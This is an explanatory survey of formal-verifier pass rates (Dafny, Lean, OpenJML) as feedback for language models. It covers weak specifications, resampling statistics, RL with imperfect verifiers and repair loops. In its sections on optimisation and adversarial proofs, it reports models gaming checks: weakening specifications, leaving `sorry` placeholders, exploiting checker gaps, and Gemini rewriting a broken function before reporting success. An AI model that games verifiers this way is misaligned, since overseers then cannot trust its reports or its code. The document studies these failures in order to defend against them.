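# Formal verifier pass rates as a feedback signal for language models, and the gap between verified and correct

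## What a formal verifier checks and what a pass rate counts

A formal verifier is a program that accepts code only if it can prove that the code meets a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the code must do. Similarly, verifiers for mathematics accept a proof only if it establishes a theorem stated in a formal language. A verifier for code covers every input that the specification allows, while ordinary testing runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. Four verifiers recur in research on language models: Dafny, OpenJML, Verus and Lean. Rustan Leino created Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, at Microsoft Research. OpenJML checks Java programs, Verus checks Rust programs, and Lean checks both mathematical proofs and programs.

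Formal verification has remained niche because it takes much more human labour than programming, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). Language models can now supply some of that labour, and a verifier can check their output without a human reading it. Researchers use the verifier's results to tell a model what to repair, choose among several attempts, search for better prompts and train models. They commonly report success as a pass rate, the share of attempts or tasks whose output the verifier accepts. A pass shows that the output meets its specification. Whether the output is also correct, meaning it does what its author wanted, depends on how good the specification was.

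### The parts of a verified program

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and proof annotations. The Dafny program below returns the largest element of a list of integers and has all three parts.

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  // specification
  requires a.Length > 0
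  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
{
  // implementation
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    // proof annotations
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, the part of the specification that limits which inputs are allowed. Here the list must have at least one element. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which constrains the result. Here `m` must be at least as large as every element and equal to some element. The symbol `==>` means "implies". The implementation starts with the first element, walks through the rest and keeps the larger value each time.

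The `invariant` lines are proof annotations, used only to help the verifier complete a proof. A loop invariant is a claim that holds before the loop begins and after every pass. In this program, the invariants amount to the postcondition restricted to the part of the list already read. They don't affect what the program computes, and the compiler leaves both them and the specification out of the executable.

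The logic behind such programs goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties a program to its precondition and postcondition. In its usual modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

`{P} C {Q}`

The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the program C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it does. (Hoare wrote this as P {Q} R, with Q as the program.) In the example, P is "the list has at least one element", C is the body of the method, and Q is the two `ensures` lines taken together. Because the triple only makes a claim about Q if C finishes, a program that loops forever satisfies every triple of this kind. Dafny rules this out by requiring, by default, a proof that each loop terminates.

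Hoare's "rules of consequence" show why a pass can establish very little. Given a proof of {P} C {Q}, they let us replace Q with any weaker postcondition (one that Q implies) and P with any stronger precondition (one that implies P), since a program that meets a demanding specification also meets a less demanding one. In the extreme case, every statement implies "true", so any program that terminates without crashing satisfies the postcondition `true`. Similarly, "false" implies every statement, so under a precondition that no input can meet, any program satisfies any postcondition. Such specifications are vacuous because they rule out no wrong behaviour.

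### From the program to the solver

Dafny checks a triple {P} C {Q} automatically by working backwards from the postcondition Q. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), which applies Dafny to mathematics problems, describes the method. Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which computes the weakest precondition, wp(C, Q). This is the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for C to end in a state satisfying Q. It remains to check whether P implies wp(C, Q).

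Take the line `if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }` and suppose that `m >= a[i]` must hold after it. For an assignment, one finds the weakest precondition by putting the new value in place of the variable, so the branch that assigns needs `a[i] >= a[i]`. The branch that does nothing needs `m >= a[i]` to hold already. Together they give

(a[i] > m ⇒ a[i] ≥ a[i]) and (a[i] ≤ m ⇒ m ≥ a[i])

which is true whatever the numbers are. Dafny encodes formulas of this sort in first-order logic and hands them to an SMT solver, usually Z3, a program that looks for values that would make a formula true. The solver works on the negation of the formula. If it establishes that no values satisfy the negation, then no counterexample exists and the program verifies.

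The verifier can't calculate backward through a loop in this way, because the number of passes is unknown in advance, so it uses the invariants instead. Each clause creates proof obligations, which are single logical claims that the verifier must prove before it accepts the program. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, every `ensures` clause produces a claim at the end of the method and at each return, every invariant produces one claim before the loop and another at the end of its body, and every array access produces a claim that the index is within range. For `Largest`, the verifier has to prove that `a[0]` exists, that the invariants hold on entry, that `a[i]` exists inside the loop, and that each pass preserves the invariants and brings the loop closer to its end. It must also derive the postcondition from the invariants once the loop has stopped, which is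 a short step because `i` then equals the length of the list, so the part already read is the whole list. Ma and colleagues sort obligations into five kinds, namely postconditions, preconditions where one method calls another, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination.

OpenJML takes a similar approach for Java. As Cok describes in *OpenJML* (2014), the tool turns preconditions into assumptions at the start of a method and postconditions into assertions at its end, translates the whole into one formula and passes it to a solver. When the solver finds a counterexample, OpenJML translates it back into the variables and lines of the source program, so that a person or a language model can act on it. When verification succeeds, the tool also checks whether any execution can reach the method's exit and each assertion. This check catches specifications that contradict themselves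 but not the postcondition `true`, because executions can still reach the exit.

A rejection does not prove that a program is wrong. Z3 cannot always prove the conditions it receives, and *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) describes how developers then have to guide it with extra assertions and lemmas. If someone deletes the last invariant from `Largest`, Dafny rejects a program that returns the right answer on every allowed input, because only that invariant states that `m` is in the list after each pass of the loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that wrong code can verify against a weak specification and that correct code can fail for lack of annotations. A pass rate can therefore overstate or understate a model's programming ability.

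### How Lean differs

Dafny's user writes hints and leaves the solver to find the proof, whereas in Lean the user or a language model writes the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the central idea is to treat statements as types and proofs as terms. A type describes what kind of thing an expression is. Just as a number ρ can have the type "real number", a proof h of the claim ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1", and checking the proof means mechanically checking that h has that type. People usually build such terms with tactics, commands that transform the current goal step by step until nothing remains to be proved.

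A small component called the kernel checks proofs. *What is the kernel?* explains that isolating it gives users a full-featured system, with automation and extensible syntax, without requiring them to trust the code behind those features. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. It should also reject an invalid proof from a language model, however the model arrived at it.

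In Lean, the theorem statement serves as the specification. For a mathematical problem, it is the whole specification. For a program, *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a proof-search system, takes the program, a precondition and a postcondition, all written in Lean, and searches for a proof term for the corresponding Hoare triple that the kernel will accept. Lean gives a very strong guarantee that the proof is valid, but no better guarantee than Dafny that the statement is the intended one. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) considers a library that defines integer multiplication incorrectly. A theorem that uses the definition may have a valid proof and still not mean what was intended. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

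### One task, three postconditions

For example, we can keep the largest-element task and its precondition fixed and vary only the postcondition. The last columns give the result on the list 3, 7, 5 and whether the program does the task.

| Postcondition | A program that passes | Result on 3, 7, 5 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | `m := 0;` | 0 | No |
| `m` is at least every element | The loop from `Largest`, then `m := m + 1;` | 8 | No |
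| `m` is at least every element and occurs in the list | `Largest` as written above | 7 | Yes |

Under the postcondition `true`, the one-line program needs no annotations. A correct program would pass as well, so the verdict cannot separate the two.

The program that returns 8 is more instructive because it has the same loop, termination argument and invariant about size as the correct program. One added line makes its answer wrong without breaking the proof. Meeting the same postcondition without computing the answer is even easier in Java, where a method can always return the largest `int` value and needs no loop.

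If the postcondition also requires that `m` occur in the list, only the largest element satisfies it. This is because if two numbers both occur in the list and each is at least as large as every element, then each is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. But this guarantees a correct result only if the program cannot change the list. Otherwise, it could fill the list with zeros and return 0, which would satisfy the postcondition. Dafny rejects that program because a method may write only to objects that its `modifies` clause lists, and `Largest` has no such clause. In a language without this default, the specification would also have to require that the list stay unchanged.

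A specification is adequate if it accepts the behaviour its author intended and rejects the rest. The example is small enough for a reader to judge adequacy by eye. This is much harder for realistic specifications, and researchers have proposed various scores as a substitute.

### What goes into a pass rate

Studies differ in what they count. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) report a "Verification Rate", the fraction of benchmark tasks for which OpenJML verifies the model's specification without errors. They allowed 300 seconds per run, so a valid specification that needed longer counts as a failure. They also left out 64 outputs that OpenJML had marked as verified while reporting an internal error.

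For most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts. They passed the error messages back after each failure and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their headline figure for Dafny, 82%, is the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model solved 67.5%. Both numbers are legitimate pass rates, but the 82% is not comparable to another paper's single-model result.

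Pass rates also differ from pass@k, a measure common in programming benchmarks: the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and with p = 0.2, five attempts give about 0.67. The measure fixes the number of tries and leaves open what counts as success, which may be a verifier's acceptance or a set of passed tests. Strictly speaking, the five attempts in the vericoding benchmark do not yield pass@5, since each later attempt builds on the errors of the one before.

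Passing verification and passing tests do not imply each other. The program `m := 0;` verifies against the postcondition `true` but fails a single test on the list 3, 7, 5. A program that always returns 7 passes that test, but Dafny would reject it against the full postcondition. Tests compare a program's output with the right answer on a few inputs, while a verifier covers every allowed input but checks only the properties in the specification. This is why some of the Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues collected come with unit tests, hidden from the model, as an additional check after verification.

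### Who writes the specification

How much a pass proves depends heavily on who wrote the specification, and published pass rates come from at least three different settings.

In the most controlled setup, a person fixes the specification and the model writes the code and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues call this vericoding, although language models produced many of their specifications by translating them from one verification language to another. Ma and colleagues also fix the specification, which the model must return unchanged, and add an easier task in which the model receives correct code and supplies only the missing annotations. A pass in this setup means that the model met a specification it did not choose.

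Other studies fix the code and have the model write the specification. Acceptance alone then carries very little information, because a model can always pass by writing a specification that requires nothing. Misu and colleagues' running example is a Java method called `changeCase`, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that admits only characters from "A" to "z" in the standard character order, and a postcondition that requires a lowercase letter to yield some uppercase letter. OpenJML accepts this specification. But the postcondition would let "b" become "Q", and it places no limit on the result for an uppercase letter. The precondition also excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles properly. The specification needs a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition, but the verifier's acceptance does not show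 that either change is needed. Even a fully precise specification can be wrong, because one that exactly describes buggy behaviour in the given code will pass.

Finally, the model may write the specification, implementation and proof from a description in ordinary language, as in VerifyThisBench, one of the benchmarks that Bursuc and colleagues survey. A pass then shows that the model's code agrees with the specification it wrote. This setting is probably the closest to everyday use, since few people who ask for a program supply a formal specification.

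### Where an accepted result can still fail

An accepted result can be wrong for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

- A step assumed instead of proved. Verification languages let users take a claim for granted, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. A result that rests on such a claim lacks a complete proof, even if the tool reports success. Ma and colleagues and Bursuc and colleagues both scan submissions for these constructs, and Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends.
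- A weak postcondition, which admits wrong results along with right ones, as with the program that returned 8.
- A precondition that excludes real inputs. If `Largest` required a list of exactly one element, the single line `m := a[0];` would pass against the full postcondition and return 3 for the list 3, 7, 5. At the extreme the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows; Dafny has an optional warning for proofs that depend on such a contradiction.
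- A specification that misstates the intent. It need not be weak. A postcondition that requires the smallest element is perfectly exact, and useless to someone who wanted the largest.
- Altered code. A model that receives a method and must specify it may return a different method. Misu and colleagues look for renamed classes, changed signatures and modified bodies, because OpenJML checks whatever file it receives and has no record of the original. The proof may be sound, but it concerns another program.
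- Errors in the tools, or in what a proof assumes about the environment in which the program runs.

Hoare wrote that a proof about a program holds provided that the implementation of the programming language conforms to the axioms used in the proof. Even integer arithmetic worried him, because machines handle overflow differently. The verifier itself can also be at fault. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) cites earlier work that found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. A soundness bug in a verifier can let a false claim through, and a faulty compiler can turn a verified program into an executable that behaves differently. Lean's small kernel reduces the risk of soundness bugs but doesn't remove it. The release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, announces a fix for a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get any theorem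 accepted.

Errors also occur in code that a proof does not cover. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running more than 105 million automatically generated trials on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The trials exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose a crash in an unverified archive parser and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program relies.

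## Why selecting on a pass can favour wrong results

### What a proof adds to testing

If the specification is right, a proof is much stronger evidence of correctness than a set of passed tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, start from a program that fails on a small share ε of its inputs. If a tester draws k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability

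(1 − ε)^k

With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 tests, this is about 0.905, so the tests miss the bug about nine times out of ten. Testers who choose inputs deliberately do better against the bugs they expect but can still miss others. For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library added two positions before halving the sum, which overflowed on very large arrays, and no test used an array large enough to show it.

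A proof has no sampling error. It can also establish properties that no algorithm decides in general. For example, no amount of testing shows that a program halts on every input, but a person or a model can often prove it for a particular program, and the verifier only has to check that proof. However, some correct programs never get a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues call this "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

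In their own experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, write Lean programs for 189 tasks from the Verina benchmark. For each program that passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. Both efforts failed for 60% of Claude's outputs and 53% of GPT's. The researchers concede that most of these programs are probably correct, so the figures measure how hard the models found proving and are weak evidence about bugs that the tests missed.

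A case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, is more direct evidence. One of its functions should list the derangements of a sequence, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself, so it failed only on unsorted inputs, and the project's tests did not catch the mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a short Lean specification that the faulty code provably violates. Their specification requires only that every accepted candidate be a derangement, so a function that accepts nothing would satisfy it. They left this gap on purpose, because they only needed to distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. But a model rewarded for meeting this specification could earn the reward by writing a function that accepts nothing.

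### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose a model's output is correct with probability p. A correct output passes with probability s, which is often below 1 because verifiers reject some correct programs. A wrong output passes with probability a, which is above 0 if the specification has gaps. A single sample then passes with probability

q = ps + (1 − p)a

and the share of passing outputs that are correct is

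ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/a, where s is the probability that a correct output passes and a is the probability that an incorrect one does. With s = 0.5 and a = 0.05, the factor is ten. If p, the share of outputs that are correct before verification, is 0.6, the odds go from 3:2 to 15:1, and about 94% of passes are correct. If p is 0.01, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, and only about 9% of passes are correct. So a verifier with the same error rates on both gives reliable passes on easy tasks and mostly wrong ones on very hard tasks.

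Now let the model try up to n times and keep the first output that passes. On a single task, with independent samples, this does not change the share at all. The first pass comes on attempt k with probability (1 − q)^(k−1) × q, and it comes then and is correct with probability (1 − q)^(k−1) × ps. The ratio is ps/q for every k. Adding up over the attempts, the chance of ending with a correct result is

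(ps/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

More samples push the second factor towards 1 but do not change the first, so the chance of success cannot exceed ps/q. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a random choice among all passing samples, again assuming that samples are independent once the task is fixed. Iyengar also shows that this limit hardly matters for small n, because compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong output, the chance of success falls by at most n times a.

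### A mixture of easy and impossible tasks

Real task sets contain tasks of varying difficulty, and on such sets resampling does lower the share. Suppose p = 0.6 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half, which the model cannot solve, with s = 0.5 and a = 0.05 on all tasks.

| Samples per task | Tasks with a pass | Tasks with a correct result | Tasks with a wrong result | Share of passes that are correct |
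|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 40.1% | 14.0% | 74% |
| 10 | 69.0% | 45.9% | 23.1% | 66% |
| 50 | 96.2% | 46.9% | 49.3% | 49% |

Resampling roughly triples the number of correct results here, but almost all of that gain comes within the first 10 samples. Between 10 and 50 samples, the pass rate rises by 27 points, while the share of tasks with a correct result rises by one point.

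This happens because the solvable tasks soon pass and drop out, while every impossible task still has a 5% chance of a wrong pass on each further attempt. A pass on the eleventh attempt is correct only about 17% of the time. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after six attempts.

For simplicity, the example uses the same value of a for every task. A formal verifier normally gives the same program the same verdict, so a is the chance that a new wrong output falls into a gap in the specification. That chance is zero for a task whose specification has no gap, but a wide gap may let a wrong output pass on an early attempt.

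### Evidence from resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early statement of the problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the standard of correctness. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing solutions, the weak model cannot match it by resampling, however many samples it draws. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

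They also tested the effect of penalising wrong solutions. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even with free computation. In an accompanying mathematical model, which divides tasks into easy and hard much as the example above does, a penalty of ten times that value meant that almost every language model did best by making no attempts. Errors rose more steeply with additional attempts for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

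Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, as Iyengar's data show. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average of 27% of the problems per attempt in a sample of 128 from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl and colleagues find that the share of passing solutions that are wrong falls as models improve. Iyengar finds that a, the share of wrong solutions that pass, rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. These findings are compatible because stronger models make fewer mistakes, though presumably subtler ones that tests are worse at catching. If every correct solution passes, 88% of passes are correct for a model with p = 0.1 and a = 0.015, compared with 97% for one with p = 0.9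 and a = 0.31. Because a can be higher for stronger models, an estimate made with one model should not be reused for a stronger one.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible policy depends on both how well the model's samples cover good outputs and the verifier's trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections.

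### Why optimisation is worse than sampling

Resampling leaves p, s and a unchanged. Training and prompt search change the model's behaviour to raise the pass rate, q, which can happen through a change in any of the three.

With p = 0.1, s = 0.5 and a = 0.05, the pass rate is 9.5% and about 53% of passes are correct. Doubling p raises the pass rate to 14%. Raising a to 1 instead raises it to 95%, but then only about 5% of passes are correct. Optimising for the pass rate alone therefore favours the second change, which may also be easier to make.

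Passing is easier if the model writes the specification. Deleting a clause from a postcondition never makes a valid proof invalid, and it requires no understanding of the task, whereas writing a correct program and proving it can be hard. Deleting a clause also raises s, since there is less to prove. If the postcondition is just `true`, s and a are both close to 1, and the share of passes that are correct is about p.

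Freezing the specification stops the model from doing this, but a can still rise because it is an average over the wrong outputs the model tends to produce, and training can move those outputs towards gaps in the specification. Both routes are forms of specification hacking, which researchers have observed in training.

### Theory of training with an imperfect verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and an update makes the above-average outputs more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the effect of verifier errors on GRPO with a differential equation. For the simplest case, in the notation used here, it is

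dp/dt = η × (s − a)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except s − a is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of s − a decides the direction. If correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones, p rises towards 1, and errors mostly affect how long this takes. If the two pass equally often, nothing is learned. If wrong outputs pass more often, p falls to 0. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and performance did change direction where s = a.

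This is much more optimistic than the result on resampling, but the two are consistent. Resampling leaves p fixed, whereas training raises it, and as p approaches 1 few wrong outputs remain that could pass the verifier. The equation also implies that if p is exactly 0 it stays there, so training would not help with the impossible half of the tasks in the example above.

The equation depends on the assumption that all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass. That describes random noise, but a gap in a specification is not random. Suppose correct programs pass half the time because their proofs are hard, while one wrong output in a hundred uses a trick that always passes and the rest fail. Then s − a is 0.49, and the equation predicts steady progress. But the trick gets the full reward every time, while correct programs get it only half the time until the model also learns to write the annotations.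 Training would therefore favour the trick at first, and might settle on it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this kind of error directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in a checker that was otherwise perfect. The outcome depended on the kind of error:

- Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.
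- Systematic rejections of correct answers also caused delay. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.
- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50. Training then stalled below the accuracy reached with a perfect checker.
- When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed to near zero. The models had learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end.

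When the magic word was "Certainly", accuracy only levelled off, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded behaviour appears at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Narrowing the accepted margin to one side of the right answer made the checker accept fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse.

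These errors were planted in an arithmetic checker, and Egashira and colleagues leave formal reasoning to later work. Natural errors can also be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that false positives did not multiply during training on test suites that were weak to begin with, which is what Rad and colleagues would predict. Even so, close to half of the reward given for false positives went to code with real bugs.

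Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. That reconciles most of the apparently conflicting results, though the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. They add that nobody has extended the theory of random errors to errors that a model can exploit. For formal verifiers, the experiments with systematic errors are probably the better guide, at least where a gap in the specification is easy to find.

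### When the problem disappears

If a = 0, the formula gives ps/ps = 1, so every pass is correct. This holds for any number of samples and any amount of optimisation. A low s then only wastes computing time, since the model can keep trying until a correct output passes. If the model cannot do the task, nothing passes.

For a to be 0, the specification must be adequate, and it must be frozen because optimisation can otherwise make it inadequate. The proof must not rest on assumed steps, and the tools must be sound. Stroebl and colleagues call proof checkers "oracle" verifiers, meaning that they have no false positives. This is right for checking the proof, but a checker can still pass a wrong solution to the task if the formal statement is not the intended one.

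### Proofs from an adversarial author

These conditions are harder to ensure with a model optimised to pass than with a person who makes honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's advice on checking proofs distinguishes honest attempts from possibly malicious ones. An honest attempt may contain errors and faulty automation, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A possibly malicious attempt needs additional checks.

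*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, part of an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a dishonest author can exploit proof assistants in many ways. An AI system may adopt an axiom that makes the proof easier but the result useless. For example, using the axiom of choice in Lean can mean that a proof no longer yields a working algorithm. Some tools also deliberately let users bypass their checks. ACL2, an older prover, has a "trust me" scope in which users can prove that 1 + 1 = 3, and Lean's facilities for extending its own syntax may allow similar tricks. Proof assistants can also have soundness bugs that allow a proof of a falsehood, and one such bug is enough to prove any theorem. The public list of these bugs in Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed entries when the essay appeared.

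The essay also warns that a proof can be valid but apply to an altered program, and gives a similar example from testing. Its authors asked an early version of Gemini, Google's language model, to write a test for a sorting function that they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported success.

One reader replied in the comments that Lean's weaknesses come from its developers' lack of effort, not from any fundamental difficulty. The reader observed that Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling a file, which undermines the whole system, but that the kernel had no known holes. (The bug fixed in Lean 4.32.2 was in the kernel, so this confidence needs some qualification.) On this view, one should distrust everything in the author's file except the finished proof, and check that proof in a clean environment.

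Rute (2025) had outlined such a tool in May on the Lean community's chat. One party writes a reference theorem, an untrusted party supplies a proof, and the tool confirms that both files state the same theorem. Rute did not want it to rely on Lean's ordinary command for listing axioms, which is user-interface code and may have bugs. In December, Rute (2025) still thought Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial settings such as AI-written proofs.

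The tool Comparator now works in much this way. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that contains the theorem without a proof, and the other party supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator's guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the user controls or trusts everything the trusted file imports and has not already compiled the other party's file.

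The remaining risk is in the kernel. A second, independent checker reduces it, because a false proof would then have to pass both. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents such a checker, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Lean's mathematical library, runs 20 to 50% slower than the original, and comes with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct.

Amrollahi and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from this defence. The kernel applies fixed rules and does not learn, so a model can cheat only through a soundness bug or a specification that fails to capture the intent, and they consider only the second a realistic threat. Agda's list of bugs suggests that they somewhat underestimate the first, although that record does not carry over directly to Lean. But the two sides agree on most of the substance. Amrollahi and colleagues work on verified AI-written code, and they recommend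 hardened proof cores and better ways of eliciting and validating specifications.

None of these tools helps if the model wrote the trusted file. The reader who defended Lean in the comments writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are at least not adversarial. Amrollahi and colleagues want experts to review each specification when a benchmark is built. They argue that this is easier than reviewing tests, because reviewers can disagree about whether a specification captures the intent but not about what it literally states. The review still takes human judgement, and by one argument no algorithm could replace that judgement, because whether a formal translation is faithful is undecidable. The reviewer must also check every imported definition the statement depends on.

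## Experiments with verifier feedback in repair loops and prompt search

Resampling uses only the verifier's verdict on each attempt, but repair loops and prompt search also use its error messages. A repair loop returns the messages to the model so that it can correct a particular output. Prompt search uses them to improve the instructions the model receives for every task. Neither method changes the model's weights.

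### How a repair loop works

In a repair loop, the model writes a candidate and the verifier checks it. If the candidate fails, a script puts it and the error messages into a new prompt, the model revises its work, and the verifier checks the revision. This continues until a candidate passes or the model has used up its budget of attempts, tokens or time.

For example, suppose a model writes the program `Largest` but omits the last invariant. Dafny reports that it cannot prove the second `ensures` line. The model adds the invariant, and the program verifies. Deleting the second `ensures` line would also have removed the error, so it matters which parts of the program the repair loop lets the model change.

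The repair prompt in *MINIF2F-DAFNY* lists Dafny's errors, repeats the original lemma (the statement to prove) and tells the model to keep the lemma's signature unchanged. Bursuc and colleagues also tell the model which turn it is on and how many it has in total. Their Lean prompt lets it leave `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in early turns, so the model can work out the proof's structure first and fill in the gaps later.

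Coding agents can run such a loop themselves. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step procedure in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes specifications, implementations and proofs for published algorithms. The agent uses the verifier's messages, empirical checks of proposed invariants, and measurements of how much work the solver does. The empirical checks take little effort and can save a lot, because an invariant that fails on an actual run cannot be proved. According to the paper, proving the obligations one at a time is not enough, since the complete program must still verify under Dafny's own configuration.

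### Early results with a fixed specification

Results from 2024 and 2025 no longer show what current models can do, but some of the comparisons are still useful. *DafnyBench* (2024) removed the invariants and assertions from 782 verified Dafny programs and tested whether models could restore them. The best models succeeded on about 54% of the programs at the first try and levelled off at about 65% after roughly five attempts. The paper attributes this plateau to the models either making poor use of the error messages or struggling with the task itself. Dafny could verify 26.9% of the programs with no annotations added, so the models contributed less than the pass rates suggest.

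*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer loop on the 189 Lean tasks that Amrollahi and colleagues later used. The models received the code and the specification and had to write only the proof. In a single trial, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, proved 4.9% of the tasks, and Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, proved 11.2%. With 64 rounds of refinement, the highest rate was 20.1%.

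Extra attempts would have raised these rates even without feedback, so Ye and colleagues also gave each model the same number of independent attempts. The loop did better for both general-purpose and specialised models. This is strong evidence that feedback helps beyond the extra attempts. But the independent attempts lacked both the previous proof and the error message, so the experiment does not show how much the message contributed by itself.

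The gains were smaller on harder tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 7.4% to 22.2% on the 108 tasks translated from Dafny benchmarks, but only from 1.2% to 6.2%, or four more proofs, on 81 harder tasks adapted from students' work. Increasing the token budget sevenfold, from 50,000 to 350,000, raised the model's overall success rate only from 9.0% to 14.3%, or ten more proofs.

Refinement also made the proofs longer. Human-written proofs averaged about 170 characters, while successful proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged more than 1,200 after 64 rounds. Presumably each repair adds steps, and the verdict doesn't reward removing any. *Lean Refactor* (2026) later ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark in a loop of up to 16 attempts, then shortened the resulting proofs by 53.5% on average. Length doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but longer proofs are harder for people to read.

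VERINA's prompt forbade `sorry`, yet `sorry` and similar cheats accounted for 49% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 28% of o4-mini's. Ye and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, but Lean only issues a warning about `sorry`, so a loop that stopped as soon as the file compiled would have counted many of them as successes.

### AxDafny and newer models

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, ran a more elaborate loop with newer models, chiefly Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. After each failure, the model received its previous attempt, the feedback on it, and a page of notes meant to preserve the lessons of all earlier attempts. A separate model call rewrote the notes after every attempt. The model had up to 20 attempts per task.

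On DafnyBench, GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting verified 54.6% of the programs in a single attempt, almost exactly the first-try rate of the best models in 2024. With the repair loop, it reached 88.9%, whereas the older models had stalled near 65%, so nearly all of its improvement over them came after the first attempt. Newer models probably make better use of error messages, though the notes and the larger budget must also have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro started higher, at 68.5%, and reached 92.7%. Most of the gains came within the first five iterations.

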